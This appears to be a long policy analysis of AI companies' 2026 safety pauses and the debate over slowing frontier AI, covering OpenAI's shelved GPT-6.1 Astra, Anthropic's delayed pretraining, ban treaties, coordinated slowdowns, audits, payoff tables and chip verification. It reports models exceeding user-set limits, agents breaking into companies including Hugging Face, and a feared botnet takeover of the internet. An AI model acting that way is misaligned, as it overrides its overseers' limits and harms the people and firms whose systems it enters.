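On 28 September, during the second pause, news came that OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

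OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is best described as prevention, because the company was responding to a fault it had seen itself. It knew that the model exceeded its limits, and the summer's incidents had shown what could follow when a capable model does that. With Claude Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic didn't know whether the model had the dangerous ability at all. OpenAI's decision was still precautionary in its timing, since the company acted before GPT-6.1 Astra had any known outside victim.

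The shelving is also stronger evidence of restraint than the earlier precautions, because OpenAI gave up a planned product instead of selling it with more filters. But OpenAI had a newer model on the market within about two months of the shelved model's planned release date. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's latest frontier model by early December. Releasing a successor doesn't by itself show that OpenAI fixed the fault.

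### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

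Some reports conflated the training delay with a pause on releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for them. It had also delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the training delay didn't affect the models customers already had.

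If Amodei's account is right, the delay in training is the clearest case of precaution here, because the model does not exist yet. He has also claimed a larger sacrifice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons, and that this had probably used up a significant part of the company's lead. This would be the longest delay either company has reported, though he did not describe the effect on Anthropic's lead until months afterwards.

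Tech Trenches' essay *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had already told investors in October, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. It also released new versions of its Claude models in September and November, so its products arrived on time. The essay concedes that Anthropic probably did move something, given the filing, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. This is sensible, and it makes the filing better evidence than the announcement.

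### How far the evidence can be trusted

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. Readers quoted by Yicai pointed out that an outsider can't easily tell a safety pause from a training run that was going badly, and some suspected marketing. The review by METR and Redwood shows that independent checks are possible and find things, but it examined OpenAI's defences, not its reasons for pausing.

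Commercial motives could lead a company to speed up or slow down. OpenAI had reasons to hurry. Yicai reports that its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and that investors were disappointed by its growth compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI also had reasons to slow down and present this as responsible. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage may lose less by postponing some of its training.

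Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay. Funds that follow a major stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. It does suggest that investors didn't regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. A reputation for care may also attract customers and staff, as Amodei has argued, so a delay can serve both safety and profit. Motives matter more for predicting a company's next precaution than for judging a single one, because a company that slows down when it is convenient may not do so otherwise.

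The most serious gap in the record concerns risks that led to no action. A developer that notices a danger and carries on needn't tell anyone, so the record is selective, as it was for asbestos and leaded petrol. Google disclosed the break-ins by Gemini about four months after they happened, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about them. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models only by reviewing old tests. Nobody can calculate how often developers respond to warnings without knowing how many warnings they had. The incidents OpenAI reported to more than 100 organisations greatly outnumber its pauses.

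A delayed release can also be less cautious than it looks. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that no developer should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. He thinks wide use would help developers improve alignment. Releasing a model that can help amateurs make weapons would be dangerous, since 90 days of public access is long enough to do harm. But he is right that withholding a model from customers while using it to build a more powerful one leaves much of the danger in place.

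### Precaution while rivals continue

The pauses of 2026 count against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument that a careful company shouldn't pause alone. Both companies stopped important work without waiting for a promise from their rivals, and both remained among the leaders. A company can evidently pause for some weeks and stay competitive, and perhaps for four months if Amodei's account of Mythos is accurate.

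No company in the record paused for longer. When the danger was unproven, the companies usually added safeguards and released the model. Their large-scale halts to training mostly came after their systems had already broken into someone else's. In every case the company that had paused also decided when it was safe to continue, and in October OpenAI did so before outside reviewers had confirmed its repairs. These precautions are real, but they are small compared with the delays recommended in many of the timing models, and they offer little evidence of what a company would do if caution threatened its position.

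Altman seems to have recognised the limit. Siddiqui reports that when Altman discussed slowing frontier development with his staff in September, he talked about coordinating a pause with rival companies.

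## The public dispute over slowing frontier AI

By the summer of 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI shared Altman's wish for coordination and wanted a way for everyone to slow down together. Campaigners outside the companies had asked for more than that. Some would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Others want companies and countries to agree to slow down, or would let development continue as long as outsiders can inspect it. A good argument against prohibition may not apply to inspection, so it matters which demand an opponent is answering.

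### Prohibition until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, so support crossed the usual political lines.

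This is a strong precautionary principle, because developers may not proceed until they have convinced scientists. The second condition, public support, goes beyond precaution, because superintelligence would stay banned if the public didn't want it, even after everyone agreed that it was safe. The statement leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree, and how many dissenters would be enough to keep the ban in place.

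Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how governments could enforce such a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting work on superintelligence. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system.

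| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed |

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, and companies have already passed it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. People could keep using existing AI, but the coalition would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and the halt might last for decades.

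Scher and colleagues begin their case for a treaty with the claim that many experts see about a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, a risk that no regulator would accept from a nuclear plant. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences said that if AI came to outperform people at everything, there would be at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. These are guesses from people with no record of forecasting such events, so they are less reliable than an accident rate, but they show that researchers in the field take the danger seriously. Even a real 10% risk wouldn't justify the treaty unless it removed more danger than it created. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, hurt financial markets and open some routes to authoritarian rule.

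### A coordinated slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

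OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. By one outsider's rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. Some of those who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it.

The request is easy to defend because it would keep open the option of slowing down. Preparing to slow down is much less disruptive than doing it, and governments probably couldn't invent inspection methods during a crisis. Nate Soares of MIRI nonetheless accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, it would be closed immediately. The comparison is fair about the size of the risk, but a bridge has one owner who can close it, and drivers can use another road. Nobody can close the AI frontier that way, which is why the signatories were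 asking for help.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slower progress now. His two reasons were that AI progress was speeding up because AI increasingly helped to build its successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

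Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers now have systems worth studying. Bostrom made a similar case for pausing late in AI development.

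In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that developers could build it safely. The first reason counts only against a unilateral pause, so Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that every relevant party joined. If he wouldn't, his case depends on the other two reasons. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that developers can build AI safely.

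A slowdown also needs a trigger. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause together if any model fails. This ties the pause to evidence rather than a fixed date, but it depends on tests that developers have found increasingly hard to interpret.

### Outside checks without a slowdown

Other proposals would have companies inspected without slowing them down. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill in the US House of Representatives that would require every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor licensed by a federal body. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is adequate against catastrophic risk. As Transformer reads the draft, however, the company would not have to follow the auditor's advice and could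 lawfully release a model that the auditor considered dangerous.

Embedded evaluators could see more than occasional auditors can, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Sceptics have less reason to refuse inspection than any other demand. If the danger is imaginary, inspectors will find little, and the companies will lose some money and privacy. Inspection is also the least protective demand, because knowing about a danger doesn't remove it.

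### Whether the danger is speculative

In 2023 another open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on AI ethics, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future threats and ignored present misuse. Someone who agreed with them could still want strict rules for the AI that people already use, since they weren't defending rapid development.

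Amodei didn't sign that letter either. In his September essay, he compares studying the alignment of 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The objection was strong in 2023, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world. It is weaker now that agents have broken into real companies without being told to. Developers losing control of an AI system is a realistic possibility in Gardiner's sense, because it has already happened on a small scale.

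The larger harms are still forecasts. An attack on the whole internet would require more capable agents than those at Hugging Face, and human extinction would require far more capable ones. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz traces most sincere disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will improve. The actual pace will become clear eventually, but if it is fast, it may become clear too late for anyone to act.

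### Andreessen's case for speed

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named the precautionary principle as an enemy and called it deeply immoral. He claimed that it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. He also wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder".

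His claim about fire is plausible for a rule like the World Charter for Nature, under which an activity stops until people understand its effects. It is wrong about the Rio Declaration, which only rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay protective measures. His claim that the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power doesn't fit its origin in German clean-air law. His claim about the harm of giving up nuclear power is better supported, as the deaths in Japan suggest.

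Calling delay murder does not help in choosing a policy. If delaying a cure counts as killing, so does releasing a system that causes a disaster, and one still has to compare the two. Amodei shares Andreessen's hope for AI and expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but Amodei would still accept some delay to make the technology safer.

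The potential benefits are a much better argument against a decades-long halt than against a slowdown of a year or two. Even Bostrom's calculations, when they count only people now alive, often favour waiting that long or longer. The treaty would also let people keep using existing AI in medicine, though it would stop them from training much more capable systems.

Amodei argues that carefully built AI systems will also be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. If he is right, it matters who is ahead in AI development.

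### The competition argument

President Trump made this argument when he rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A more careful version is that if one company or country slows down alone, someone less careful will build the technology first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, game theorists' term for a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

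Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100. If both race or both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A disaster would cost each of them 200. Its probability is 5% if both hold back, 15% if one races and 25% if both race. Subtracting each developer's expected loss from its market share gives these payoffs, with the first developer's figure first.

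| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 40, 40 | −20, 60 |
| First races | 60, −20 | 0, 0 |

The first developer is better off by 20 if it races, whatever the second does, because it gains 40 in market share and bears only 20 of the extra expected loss. The rest of the loss falls on its rival. The second developer reasons the same way, so both race and get 0, although each would get 40 if both held back.

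The competition argument is therefore right that a developer can lose by holding back alone. But precaution is still in both developers' interest if they can agree to it and trust each other to comply. The public has an even stronger interest in precaution, since a disaster would harm many people who own no part of either company.

The result also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If each developer stood to lose 1,000, one that raced would add 100 to its own expected loss to gain 40 in market share. Each would then hold back regardless of what the other did. This is a problem for anyone who says that AI might kill everyone but races anyway.

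One reply is that one developer racing alone creates nearly all the danger. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 1,000 for each developer, and its probability is 5% if both hold back, 24% if one races and 25% if both do. A developer whose rival holds back gets 0 by holding back and −150 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −230 by holding back and −200 by racing. Each therefore does best by matching the other, which resembles the reasoning behind Anthropic's changed pause commitment. In this version, neither developer gains by cheating, so good evidence that the other is holding back would be enough for each to hold back too.

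Competition between American companies is easier to restrain than competition between countries, because Congress could bind all the companies with one law. Without such a law, Amodei says, some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult. No legislature can bind competing countries in the same way. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought an agreement between the United States and China might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. If the six-month estimate is still roughly right, it is a reason to avoid a long American pause, but not a short one. Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

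To protect that lead, Amodei wants tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger measures against the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they would also give China a reason to suspect that an offer of mutual restraint was meant to keep it behind.

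### What verification would need

In the first version of the payoff example, each developer gains by secretly breaking an agreement, so the agreement holds only if developers expect a high enough chance of being caught. Suppose that if a developer is caught in time, its rival starts racing too and both get 0. If d is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 60(1 − d) on average. That is less than the 40 from keeping the agreement when d is above one third, so even mediocre inspection would work. But if undetected cheating could win a permanent lead worth 400, d would have to exceed 90%. Inspection therefore needs to be more reliable when people expect superintelligence to be more decisive.

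Scher and colleagues' plan concentrates on chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones and few companies can make them. The plan has three main tasks.

1. **Find existing chips.** Intelligence and police agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers.
2. **Track new chips.** Monitors would follow them from the factory so that nobody could smuggle them to a secret site.
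3. **Monitor their use.** Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. (Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to check whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of that work.

Algorithmic research is harder to monitor than chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, after two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limit or stop the research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues propose stopping the research through legal bans, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, but they concede that advances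 in AI could make the treaty less effective.

A slowdown might be harder to verify than a ban. Under a ban, inspectors look for training runs above a fixed size. They also need an agreed measure of progress to enforce a slowdown, and the one OpenAI proposed is hard to compare between laboratories. Embedded evaluators could help by watching the training, if companies let them. The United States and China would have to let evaluators they both trust into their companies, or find another way to check, which is much more to ask than exchanging information.

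### Who would hold the power to stop development

An authority that can stop every dangerous training run must be able to find large groups of chips, question researchers and punish those who disobey. It could use the same powers against rivals, or keep a ban in place long after the danger had passed. Daniel Faggella, a commentator who supports "Pacing the Frontier", describes two terrible extremes, "international tyranny and lock-in" and the uncontrolled release of powerful AI. In September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times made a similar complaint about one country holding back another. Alberto Romero quotes its charge that Amodei's plan would restrain China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

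The MIRI treaty is the proposal most open to this objection. Its executive council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and the drafters would keep it small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other countries would have to accept limits set by two rival governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, since governments could use advanced AI for surveillance and propaganda. They may well be right, because a government or company that controlled a superintelligence would have more power than an inspectorate that prevented one. But the treaty's supporters still need a way to end the halt, such as an expiry date after which the council would have to justify it again.

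The objection is weak against auditors who can publish a warning but can't stop anything. Companies might still use audit rules to burden smaller competitors. Legislators can limit this by exempting small developers. A Utah bill, for example, applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year.

### Rules written too early

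An article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that many American proposals treat AI as uniform and unchanging, so their definitions may not fit future models. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, adds that states may adopt conflicting definitions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most.

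The worry that rules will become outdated is reasonable. A limit on computation like MIRI's that suits today's algorithms will soon be too loose as algorithms improve. This supports rules that officials can revise, like the provisional measures the European Commission described in 2000. It is a weaker argument for having no rules, because when technology changes quickly, a rule that comes late can be useless too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello.

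Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote the Utah bill, made the same argument against a proposal in Congress to bar state rules on AI for three years. Keith quotes him as saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". A freeze on new rules also rests on a guess about what AI will be like when the freeze ends, and states couldn't make new rules in the meantime if that guess proved wrong.

### The position of the US government

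The Trump administration has mostly resisted binding rules on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the policy from a December 2025 executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It had already helped to defeat Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Officials wrote in February that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not call for a slowdown, so the administration was resisting even the mildest of the three demands.

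It has been more willing to accept voluntary measures. Amodei notes that September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed the same month to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

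On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump restated his opposition to strict AI rules. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation", while Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the phrase as "robust regulation". Only the first wording could leave room for strong American rules. In both versions, he also opposed "anything to control" AI, which he called "almost completely good", but said that people had to manage its bad elements carefully.

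Trump's officials described a more cautious policy towards China. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks. The US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before they met, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option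 to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough at the summit.

None of these agreements limits development or lets either side inspect the other. An incident channel is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. Shared testing methods could matter more, because inspectors from two countries can't enforce a common limit unless they agree on how to measure a model.

American policy may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats are eager to investigate AI companies, but that it is unclear what any legislation would contain. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its original text would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in those areas. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of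 its two sponsors, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could demand more.
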